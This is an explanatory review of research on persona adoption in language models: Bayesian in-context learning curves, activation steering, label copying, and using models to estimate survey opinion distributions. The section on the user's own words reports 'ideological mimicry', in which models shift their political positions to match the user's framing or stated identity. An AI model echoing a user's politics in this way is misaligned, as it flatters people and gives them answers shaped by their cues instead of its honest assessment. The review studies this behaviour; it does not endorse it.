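Bigelow and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour by *activation steering*, which alters a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They recorded the activations for persona-matching and for opposite answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then added a multiple *m* of that direction to the activations at one layer, leaving the weights and the prompt unchanged.

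Within a moderate range, steering changed the log-odds roughly in proportion to m, whatever the number of examples. The full formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a is the strength of the steering direction. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the term a·m as a change of prior, because it does not depend on what the prompt contains. Steering towards the persona moves the S-curve to the left, so that fewer examples are enough, and steering away from it moves the curve to the right.

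The table continues the illustration with hypothetical figures and a prior of 2%. In the last two columns, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. In the last column, steering also multiplies the odds by four.

| Examples | Each doubles the odds | Square-root evidence | Square-root evidence with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 3 | 14% | 6% | 21% |
| 6 | 57% | 10% | 31% |
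| 10 | 95% | 15% | 42% |
| 32 | over 99% | 51% | 80% |
| 100 | over 99% | 95% | 99% |

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the likelier one:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the illustration, steering lowers this number from about 32 to 13. In the experiments, the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

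Across all numbers of examples and steering strengths, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For each pair of model and persona, the researchers predicted the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, after estimating a, b, γ and α from the other strengths with the same numbers of examples. The result shows that a simple formula can fill in gaps in a set of measurements, but not that it can predict the curve for a new opinion before anyone measures it, because the prior is one of the fitted numbers. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and a single prompt may behave differently.

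Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula also held for a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The correlation was again 0.98, and the model took on the personas after only a few examples. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that models express readily, such as an interest in science. The formula no longer held under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards an even split between yes and no. On Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

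Calling the steering term a prior is partly a convention, because adding a constant amount of evidence to a sum of log-odds has exactly the same effect as raising the starting point. The substantive finding is that the effects of steering and examples add up on this scale, so a given amount of either changes the model's probabilities most when the model is close to undecided.

### Where the behaviour departs from Bayes' rule

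An S-curve is weak evidence for Bayesian inference, because other formulas can produce similar curves. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used a Bayesian formula to predict how GPT-2 models improve with more examples. It was about as accurate as existing formulas, with the advantage that separate terms represent the prior and how efficiently the model learns from each example.

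Shuffling the examples is a sharper test, because if their effects add up, the order of independent examples should not matter. Order did matter in Haller and colleagues' prompts of sixty political answers, where the last example strongly influenced the prediction. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random prompts, which hides effects of this kind.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether a model's forecasts drift. If a Bayesian forecaster gives the next coin flip a 30% chance of heads and then imagines many possible continuations, its later forecasts must still average 30% across them. This is called the *martingale property*. On simulated coin flips, the models mostly satisfied it over short runs of their own predictions but clearly violated it over longer ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also violated it in a test that used sentences instead of numbers.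 These models are now old, and none of the tests concerned opinions, but the result fits the other evidence that Bayes' rule describes the general shape of a model's response to examples better than the details.

### Opinions that lie on no single axis

Bigelow and colleagues tested only two-sided concepts, a persona against everything else. Even their one task with three labels had a single axis, from the labels' usual meanings to swapped ones. Political opinions rarely fit on one axis. A person can want higher taxes and less immigration, and knowing one of these views may be little help in predicting the other. *Where is the Mind?* hypothesises that a model's character at any moment is a combination of positions along many directions, in which recognisable personas form stable regions.

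Bayes' rule itself has no trouble with many types of speaker. The probability of an answer y is then an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each type is after the examples:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x)

The two-sided version merges disagreement within a group and uncertainty about which group the speaker belongs to, but this formula separates them. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of the persona's answer equals the probability of the persona. This works if everyone of that type answers alike, but people in a group often differ. Even if a model put all its probability on the speaker being a random American from Pew's 2021 survey, it should give "somewhat good" a probability of only 0.56 on the question about the European Union and climate change. A model that spread its probability over several groups could give the same figure, so its answer to that one question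 would not distinguish the two cases.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, examined the model's internal state along more than one axis. They gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of first-person statements, without yes or no answers, from one of three personas: psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness. They expressed that state as a mixture of three reference states, one per persona, and treated the shares as the model's belief. The psychopathy share rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.50 after four, 0.60 after sixteen and 0.95 after 128, again with diminishing returns.

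When lists mixed statements from two personas, Yan and colleagues found that a persona's internal share rose almost in a straight line with its proportion of the statements. This result is harder to explain as a guess about a single speaker. If 24 of 32 statements came from one persona and 8 from the other, and each statement doubled the odds of its own persona, a reader who assumed one speaker would favour the majority persona by about 65,000 to 1. Yan and colleagues describe the result as a graded belief, but it looks more like a blend of two speakers than a judgement about which one is present. A blend could be useful for representing a divided group, but simply averaging the statements would also produce one. Yan and colleagues also did not test whether altering these internal states in the pretrained models changed the answers.

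*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides another kind of evidence that needs no answer labels. When a model reads text written in some role, it gives the actual words a low probability at first and a higher one as it reads on. If the prompt has already set up the same role, the probability is high from the start. The paper suggests a Bayesian interpretation, which it calls speculative, in which the model moves from the assistant character towards the role as evidence accumulates. A model that only adjusted to the vocabulary would show a similar rise in probability.

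### Copying labels and format

Examples also show a model which answers are available, how long they should be and which appear most often. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in classification examples with random ones lowered performance only slightly, and that much of the benefit came from the format, the set of labels and the kind of text in the examples. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied with factors such as the size of the model and the wordiness of the template.

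Models can copy the labels in their examples even when the meaning of the input calls for a different answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small pretrained models eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models chose "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. With assorted nonsense words as labels, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, since a model should learn nothing about the task from random nonsense. That conclusion depends on which hypotheses one allows, because a reader could reasonably infer from such a prompt that nonsense words are the expected answers. Liu also grants that identical labels are strong evidence for a task whose answer never changes.

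Simple copying is less likely to explain the results of the persona experiments. In Bigelow and colleagues' data, the persona's answer was "yes" to half the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model that always repeated the more common label would be right about half the time. Choi and Li also tested three examples that the persona would endorse, so every example answer was "yes". With randomly chosen examples of this kind, Llama-2 still gave the persona's answer to 91.5% of new statements, although the right answer to half of them was "no". Chat formatting may explain part of the contrast with Liu's results. Liu found that chat formatting reduced the accuracy loss from identical labels to 18 points in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B.

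A more selective form of copying is harder to rule out. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied how three pretrained models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sort sentences under invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. At each label, the network stores the class of the sentence before it. For a new sentence, other parts of the network copy the labels stored with a matching class. Replacing one example's sentence with one of the other class, while keeping its label, shifted the odds between the labels by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the odds by only about 8%.

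Such a lookup could produce many of the yes/no results without any representation of a speaker. A model could match a new callous statement to earlier callous statements and copy their "yes". This might also help explain the diminishing returns, because Gao and Gao found that each copying component has a roughly fixed amount of attention to divide among the matching examples. The lookup could be the mechanism behind the behaviour that the Bayesian account describes, so the two need not conflict. They lead to different predictions when no example resembles the question. If the examples are about guns and the question is about vaccines, a model could still infer the speaker's likely view on vaccines, but it would have nothing similar to copy. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) also reports that accuracy drops sharply but not to zero when the right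 label appears in none of the examples, which pure copying does not explain.

The balance of the example answers in a prompt matters under either explanation. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) reports that an unbalanced set of example answers lowered accuracy by 24.62 percentage points in a simulated travel survey.

### When the user's own words steer the model

Users can steer a model in much the same way without intending to. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this *ideological mimicry*, meaning that the model's expressed position moves towards the politics signalled in the conversation. They tested seven open-weight and three closed models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one test, they asked the same policy question in each side's vocabulary, for example with "undocumented migrants"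 in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other.

Changing the terms made the open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of matched comparisons and the closed models in 4.2%. Switches were more common in multiple-choice answers (24.0% and 7.3%) than in free text (9.8% and 1.2%). Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice comparisons, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The free-text figures are less certain because other language models judged which side each reply took. For the open-weight models, the free-text rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge.

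Political assumptions built into the question changed answers by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also put invented user biographies before neutral survey questions. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, by 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

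One reading of these results, on the Bayesian account, is that loaded words are evidence about the kind of conversation under way and so about which reply fits it. But the model is producing another speaker's reply to the user, so inferring the user's politics would not by itself require agreement. Training on human preferences may also have rewarded agreement with the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not compare models before and after each stage of training, so they cannot say which cause matters more. A model may also be responding partly to a real difference in meaning, because the paired terms are not exact synonyms. Whatever the cause, the wording of the final question can steer the answer as well as the examples can, so a fair comparison of two sets of examples has to keep that wording the same.

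## Do examples represent a group better than naming the group?

Naming a group and adding examples usually matches its opinions more closely than naming it alone, but the gain varies widely with the questions. How a researcher extracts the answer from the model can matter more than the prompt. Meister and colleagues tested both in 2024 by having five models estimate the opinion distributions of real groups under three prompts. The first named no group. The second, a persona prompt, asked for the answers of a group such as Democrats. The third named the group and gave its real answer shares on five similar questions. No prompt gave examples without naming the group, so the benchmark measures what examples add to a name.

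### The benchmark

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Opus and Haiku, and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Newer models have replaced all of them, so their scores are useful for comparing prompts but a poor guide to how accurate current models are.

Two of the three sets of questions came from existing surveys. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from 500 in OpinionQA on which American groups often disagree. The target groups were Democrats, Republicans, men, women, and Black and white Americans. The other set was 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that divide countries sharply. On one of them, 95% of respondents in Pakistan and 6% in Japan said drinking alcohol was morally unacceptable.

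The researchers collected the third set themselves, to test whether the results held for opinions that are not openly political. They showed 346 people summaries of books that The New York Times had picked as the best of the past two decades, and asked them to rate on a four-point scale how likely they were to read each one. Each person rated 26 of the 235 books. Republicans were more interested than Democrats in *Washington's Crossing*, about the Revolutionary War, and less interested in Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*.

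The score is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the group's real one, averaged over questions and groups, so lower is better. The table shows the results when the models stated percentages. The last column shows the score for giving every answer an equal share.

| Questions and prompt | GPT-4 | Opus | Llama 3 70B | Haiku | GPT-3.5 | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
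| OpinionQA, no group named | 0.400 | 0.452 | 0.396 | 0.427 | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| OpinionQA, group named | 0.181 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.222 | 0.292 | 0.381 |
| OpinionQA, name and examples | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.381 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, country named | 0.319 | 0.275 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.397 | 0.486 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, name and examples | 0.237 | 0.208 | 0.234 | 0.252 | 0.314 | 0.486 |
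| Books, no group named | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.265 | 0.219 | 0.223 |
| Books, group named | 0.248 | 0.285 | 0.257 | 0.297 | 0.239 | 0.223 |
| Books, name and examples | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.208 | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.223 |

On OpinionQA, naming the group reduced the error more than adding examples did. Averaged over the five models, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.23 when the prompt named the group, and to 0.20 when it also contained examples. Most of the further drop from examples came from Opus. For GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, it was within the margin of error. These models apparently already encoded a good deal of information about how Democrats or women tend to answer American political questions. Examples helped more for countries, where they lowered every model's error by 0.07 to 0.09.

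On books, naming the group made all five models worse. With examples, every model except GPT-3.5 did better than it had without steering, but even the best score, 0.207, is only slightly better than equal shares. Part of the reason is that the target is noisy, because each group's distribution for a book is based on about 18 ratings. Thirty random draws from these distributions miss them by 0.115 on average. By the same calculation, 18 ratings would miss the wider group's views by about 0.15, so a model that knew exactly what Democrats in general thought of each book would still score around 0.15. This left the models little room to beat equal shares, and they used only a small part of it, even with examples.

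Meister and colleagues report that examples worked better than the persona prompt for human guessers and for every model except GPT-3.5. That exception comes from the scores for strings of thirty answers, where examples raised GPT-3.5's error on OpinionQA from 0.317 to 0.339 and barely changed it on books. When GPT-3.5 stated percentages, examples lowered its error on all three datasets. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), however, reports that few-shot prompts do not consistently improve the match across datasets, models and ways of obtaining the distribution.

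### Democrats who want to read everything

When a persona prompt named the group, the models overestimated how likely Democrats were to read the books. Averaged over all the books and all five models, the simulated Democrats answered "very unlikely to read" 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12%. Giving the models five examples of how Democrats had rated similar books narrowed the gap considerably. People who guessed Democrats' ratings from the name alone also overestimated them, but by less.

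Meister and colleagues describe this as a stereotype that Democrats read more than Republicans. The models could be wrong about Democrats in particular, overestimate how many books anyone wants to read, or both. Ratings from any group would help with the second error, because they show that most people turn down most books. Using Republicans' ratings of the five similar books to estimate Democrats' views would help distinguish the two errors, but the researchers do not report this test. The models' estimates were closer to the groups' ratings when the prompt named no group, so the name itself must have added error, which suggests that the models do have this stereotype.

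### Three ways to read out a distribution

How one reads opinions from the model affects these scores as much as anything in the prompt. Meister and colleagues compared token probabilities, sequences of thirty answers and stated percentages. If a model samples its answers from its token probabilities, those probabilities match the share of each answer one would get by asking the same question many times in separate conversations.

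The prompt in the biased-coin test gave the probability of heads, so the large error in GPT-4's token probabilities came from how its answer was read out, not from missing information.

The same thing happened with opinions. Token probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two answers, so they score badly for the same reason as a model that always gives the majority answer.

| GPT-4's readout | OpinionQA, group named | OpinionQA, name and examples | All three sets, both prompts |
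|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.507 | 0.491 | 0.550 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| Thirty answers | 0.238 | 0.204 | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.229 |
| *Equal shares* | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

GPT-4 does much worse than a method that uses no information about anyone when it is measured by token probabilities, but it ranks second in the benchmark, just behind Opus, when it is measured by stated percentages. With the group named on OpinionQA, switching from token probabilities to stated percentages lowered GPT-4's error by 0.326, while adding examples to the stated percentages lowered it by 0.002. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) later used stated percentages because of this result.

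The rescaled row shows that the token probabilities contained useful information but exaggerated it. *Temperature scaling* raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales them all to sum to one. With τ = 3, for instance, probabilities of 96% and 4% become 74% and 26%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. This helped GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a lot and Llama 3 hardly at all. The researchers chose τ separately for each dataset and prompt to fit the real answers, so a pollster without those answers could not copy the procedure exactly. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* also corrected token probabilities using human answers, and the corrected probabilities gave the best match in 10 of 24 settings.

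Whether examples seem to help can depend on how researchers read out the model's prediction. On OpinionQA, examples slightly lowered GPT-3.5's error when it stated percentages, from 0.292 to 0.280, but raised the error of its token probabilities from 0.339 to 0.519. *Speak vs. Know* reran the three datasets on six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its published scores imply that examples made the token probabilities less accurate for all six models on OpinionQA, by 0.01 to 0.09, and more accurate for all six on books. A study that used only token probabilities could therefore conclude that examples reduce accuracy on political questions, even if they would improve the percentages the same models state.

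### Knowing a distribution without sampling from it

Meister and colleagues measure a *knowledge-to-simulation gap*, the percentage by which a model's error grows when it writes thirty answers instead of stating percentages. GPT-4's error rose from 0.229 to 0.278, a gap of 21%. The gap was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 and 44% for Opus, which was the best model at stating percentages. Some of the increase is the chance error that any thirty draws would have.

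Asking for a sequence of answers is also an easier test than asking for one answer at a time in separate conversations, as a researcher does when simulating individual respondents. In a sequence, the model can see its earlier answers and balance the next ones against them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o with separate conversations. They told it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and asked 200 times. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The instruction clearly affected its answers, but it always gave the likelier one instead of producing the requested mixture.

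When the same model wrote lists of twenty answers, the proportion of each answer was nearly right. But the answers came in almost the same order in every list, which independent draws could not produce. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model constructs a list with the right proportions instead of sampling. In that respect, a list is more like a percentage stated by the model than like the answers of thirty simulated people.

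Raising the sampling temperature, the setting that makes a model's choices more random, does not solve the problem. On some targets, the log-probabilities of GPT-4o's top two answers differed by more than 14. A temperature of T divides that difference by T, and a 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Reaching that split would require a temperature of roughly 17 (14/0.85), but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

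To simulate a survey, Jang and colleagues wrote 100 persona prompts with realistic combinations of race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions once as each persona. The pooled answers differed from the American distribution by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked once for the percentages, without personas. Matching the personas to the demographics of the people who had really answered each question did not help (0.48). Real people with the same demographics disagree with one another, but in a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer every time. Pooling such answers can reproduce differences between demographic types but loses most of the disagreement within them.

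Stated percentages had a lower error than the pooled personas even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's percentages were least accurate (0.34 compared with 0.49).

For simulations that need an answer from each respondent, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona from one call to the next. This lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety was not just noise. The simulated respondents were still much less accurate than the stated percentages.

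Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. On five stated targets, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B had an average error of 0.20 and the instruction-tuned version 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B showed smaller differences in the same direction. Jang and colleagues found the same problem in newer models when they repeated the tests on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2. Lists of twenty answers were never more than 0.05 from the target, but single answers missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests. GPT-5.4 came closer than most, but when told to pick evenly among five numbers, it chose one number 46% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same number in every conversation.

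Stated percentages, however, are too even. *Speak vs. Know* measures spread on a scale from 0 (all the weight on one answer) to 1 (equal shares). Human answers averaged 0.75, stated percentages 0.85 and token probabilities 0.32. In a separate test on the World Values Survey, the top answers from the two readouts were about equally close to the most common human answer. The advantage of stated percentages is therefore mostly that their spread is closer to that of human answers.

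Under persona prompts, the model's stated percentages and its token probabilities gave different top answers on 28% of questions in the three datasets. The paper proposes mixing the two distributions, with the weight set so that the mixture nearly always keeps the top answer of the token probabilities. This cut the disagreement to 4% but raised the average error from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture makes sense for someone who wants to know what a deployed model will say, but a pollster who only wants the group's shares is better off with the stated percentages.

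### Human guessers and borrowed survey data

Meister and colleagues also gave the task to crowd workers, leaving out the questions about countries because few workers would know enough to answer them. The workers' average error on OpinionQA and books was 0.250. On the same questions, when the models stated percentages, the error was lower for GPT-4 (0.204), Opus (0.219), Llama 3 (0.225) and Haiku (0.235), and higher for GPT-3.5 (0.259). Examples also reduced the workers' error on books, from about 0.28 to 0.24. On OpinionQA, the error fell from 0.322 to 0.278 for workers judging a group they did not belong to, and from 0.297 to 0.283 for those judging their own group.

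In this comparison, the best models of 2024 estimated group opinion somewhat better than a typical online worker given the same examples. This is a modest achievement, because earlier research had found that Americans are poor judges of what the other party thinks. The researchers also point out that nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about one another.

The main limit of the comparison between prompts is that the few-shot examples contain real survey data. A persona prompt requires only the group's name, while the few-shot prompt requires the group's measured answers to five related questions. It would be surprising if this extra information did not help, and it is unclear how much the model contributes beyond it. A simple statistical method that used the same five distributions would be a natural baseline, but the benchmark compares the models only with human guessers,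 equal shares for every answer, and a rule that always gives the majority answer.

The need for data also limits where the method is useful. A pollster who adds a question to a regular survey has plenty of earlier answers to show the model, but someone studying a small group that surveys barely reach may have none, or only noisy ones, and has to rely on the name. Both survey sets consist of questions on which groups disagree, and this favours any prompt that identifies the group. The results on books suggest that a name can do harm where the group's politics is a poor predictor of the answer.

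### Newer models and described personas

Two audits from 2026 tested how far newer models follow a political persona without examples. Most of their prompts describe the persona's beliefs, often at length, which gives the model much more information than "a group of Democrats" does. Neither audit compared the answers with those of real people who hold the views, so both measure how controllable the models are, but not how accurately they represent those people.

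Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words, at three strengths from moderate to radical, and had each model answer a 70-question political test ten times as each persona. The persona accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The researchers acknowledge that the persona percentages are high partly because they designed the personas to cover the political range. But no model refused to leave its usual position, since that would have raised the percentage due to the choice of model.

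Stronger descriptions did not always produce stronger opinions. Five of the seven models gave *less* left-wing economic answers as a radical leftist than as the middle-strength leftist. The audit also shows that models can look easier to steer to the right or to the left depending on the measure. On axes from 0 to 100, the strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and the strongest left-wing one by 38. But six of the seven started on the economic left, so they had more room to move right, and the left-wing persona still ended closer to its extreme, 8 points away compared with 11.

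The models had more trouble with combinations of views. When Bućan and colleagues asked for an economic and a social position at once in a follow-up test, all seven models came closer to the target for the familiar pairings (economically left with socially progressive, and right with traditional) than for left with traditional or right with progressive. In another test, the personas specified only views on the economy and government authority, but the models' social values still shifted by 32 to 62 points from one persona to another. The authoritarian right-winger became a traditionalist in every model, though the prompt had not mentioned tradition. The models added opinions that nobody had requested, much as the models of 2024 attributed a love of books to Democrats. The questionnaire may partly explain these shifts, since its items can link one axis to another.

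Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a similar pattern in eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They used the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement online questionnaire, in 14 languages and with many variations of wording and answer order. For each persona, they counted how often the model's answers matched the persona's direction, which would happen half the time by chance. Larger models followed the personas more clearly. With a libertarian-left persona, the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) answered 50% of the social questions in the expected direction, and the largest (27 billion) answered 94% that way. Long descriptions shifted the larger models' answers more than short labels did, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

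The authoritarian leftist was the exception. All models but the smallest were counted, and they gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic questions but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. Refusals do not explain this, because a search of the models' written explanations found refusal phrases in only 0.04% of cases. In one reply, the largest Gemma model argued against retribution, saying that offenders should be rehabilitated and that crime has social roots. A real authoritarian leftist might say the same, and without data from such people nobody can tell whether the model or the questionnaire is wrong. Neither audit tried examples, which could show a model an unusual combination of views directly if they were individual people's answers rather than a group's percentages.

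## How accurate are current models when shown real survey answers?

The strongest current models estimate a population's answers about as accurately as a poll of a few dozen people, and showing them real results from the same survey makes them considerably more accurate. Bang and colleagues measured this in November 2026 by giving models group percentages as examples, much as Meister and colleagues had done with 2024 models. But a model can get a group's totals right and still simulate its members badly, because each member's answers also have to be plausible in combination.

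### Accuracy counted in respondents

Bang and colleagues express a model's accuracy as the size of the random poll that would do equally well. If a share θₖ of the population would choose answer k, the variance of one respondent's answer is

V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)

In a random sample of n people, the expected squared error of the shares, added up over the answers, is V/n. Let G be the model's average squared error. The model is *worth r respondents* if G equals V/r, so

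r = V / G

On Pew's question about the European Union and climate change, the American shares give V = 0.615. A model that gave every answer an equal share would have a squared error of 0.185 and be worth 3.3 respondents. A model that always gave the majority answer would be worth 2.3, and one whose only error was to move six percentage points from "somewhat bad" to "somewhat good" would be worth 85. A model can do unusually well or badly on one question, so Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing.

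Large differences in r can correspond to modest differences in error, measured in percentage points, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. On a question that splits a population 60 to 40, the typical error is 8.8 points with 31 respondents, 6.9 with 50 and 1.5 with 1,000.

A pollster can also use this unit to combine a model with a small poll. If the model's prediction is counted as r extra respondents alongside n real ones, the resulting estimate is equivalent to a poll of n + r people. Bang and colleagues tested this by setting the weights on six survey programmes and applying them to a seventh. With a combination of models, 20 real respondents became equivalent to 43, and 100 to 123. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) had already proposed a measure in respondents, based on how many simulated answers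 a researcher can use before the confidence intervals become falsely narrow. On the older surveys, Bang and colleagues' approximation of that measure is roughly half of r.

### Sixteen models without examples

The study covers sixteen models from six developers, from open models with 7 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models had no access to search. Thirteen stated percentages, and for the three smallest the researchers used rescaled token probabilities. The table gives the worth of some models, and of three estimates that need no model, on 961 older questions and on the 250 from polls taken after the models were trained.

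| Source of the estimate | Older questions | New polls |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4 | 5 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 | 13 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 | 17 |
| Five open models, 7 to 27 billion parameters | 6–8 | 7–11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |

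On the new polls, the second row covers only the 101 questions for which such answers existed, and the third row only 24. On the older questions, using another country's result as the prediction was more accurate than every open model.

Claude Fable 5.2 may have memorised some of the older results. It was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, but only between 13 and 79 on the other six programmes. The models ranked in almost the same order on the new polls as on the older ones. They were worth more respondents on the new polls because most of these come from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better.

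Combining the answers of several models hardly helps. All sixteen together, with the best possible weights, were worth 25 respondents on the older questions, compared with 23 for Claude Fable 5.2 alone. When Claude Fable 5.2 missed a share by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Having a model simulate a panel of sixteen personas didn't consistently help either, and it reduced what GPT-6.1 Sol was worth from 20 respondents to 16.

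### Results from the same survey

Bang and colleagues tested examples on 246 questions from five weekly Economist/YouGov polls of American voters. They put the real results for some questions in the prompt and had the model estimate the rest of the same poll. Without examples, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31.2 respondents. Three results raised this to 38.5, ten to 45.3, and half the survey (29 questions on average) to 50.5. Adding the predictions of the twelve other models that stated percentages, instead of real results, raised the 31.2 only to 32.7.

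These figures are averages over five random choices of questions. With half the survey, the figure ranged from 46 to 54 depending on the choice. All thirteen models improved, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.0. The weakest gained least, with Mistral Small 24B going from 9 respondents to 11.

The polls took place after the models were trained, so the models might have become more accurate simply because the results brought them up to date. The researchers tested this on 206 of the questions by showing the models 29 equally recent results from other sources.

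| Real results in the prompt | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 26 | 24 | 27 |
| Other pollsters, same week | 31 | 23 | 27 | 25 |
| Same pollster, week before | 33 | 27 | 27 | 29 |
| Other half of the same survey | 54 | 52 | 49 | 38 |

Recent news evidently accounts for little of the gain. Much of it comes from *batteries*, which are sets of questions with the same form, such as whether people view each of several politicians favourably. On the 61 questions for which the prompt contained another item from the same battery, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 23 respondents to 125. On the other 185 questions, the four models that benefited most gained 28% to 41%, and the remaining nine gained only 2% to 19%. So for most models, examples help mainly when one of them closely resembles the new question.

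Some of the gain may also be specific to the poll. The examples and the target questions share a sample of respondents and a pollster's methods, and Bang and colleagues list this overlap as a limitation. If a week's sample happens to lean to one side, the examples could reveal that lean, and the model would predict that poll better without knowing more about the public.

Unlike the 2024 benchmark, the study compares prompting with ordinary statistics using the same real answers. Claude Fable 5.2 with half the survey in its prompt was worth 54 respondents on one of the random splits. Using the same results to correct estimates the model had made without them gave at most 38 with simple arithmetic and 34 with a trained statistical model. The statistical model was worth 9 when trained on only the question texts and survey data, without the language model's estimates. The language model therefore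 contributes a great deal beyond the numbers in its prompt.

The choice of examples also matters. Bang and colleagues selected ten questions so that each remaining question was worded similarly to at least one of them. For five of the six models tested, this reduced the squared error by 10% to 24% compared with the average random selection. The examples need not be very precise, since samples of 100 people per question preserved at least 79% of the gain.

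But a pollster who can still ask the target question is better off asking it. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people each question and adding Claude Fable 5.2's estimate was as accurate as polling 81 people. Interviewing 100 people on half the questions and using the results as examples for the other half was as accurate as polling 72. When a question had appeared in an earlier weekly poll, typically 12 days before, the old result alone was as accurate as polling 286.

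### Why one true answer corrects another

Suppose a model estimates that 60% of adults and 75% of Democrats support a policy, and a poll finds that only 50% of adults do. The model is probably too high for Democrats as well. Adding its estimated gap of 15 points to the poll result gives 65%. If the real figure for Democrats is 66%, the error has shrunk from nine points to one. Bang and colleagues call this correction an *anchor*:

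anchored estimate = θ′ + (c − c′)

Here c is the model's prediction for the target, c′ its prediction for a related quantity, and θ′ the true value of that quantity. The error that remains is the difference between the model's two errors, so whatever they have in common cancels. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, anchoring multiplies the model's worth by

1 / (2(1 − ρ))

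This is 2.5 when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 0.5, anchoring does not improve the estimate, and when ρ is lower, it makes the estimate worse. High correlation between two *models* instead reduces the benefit of averaging them, which multiplies their worth by 2/(1 + ρ), or only 1.11 when ρ is 0.8.

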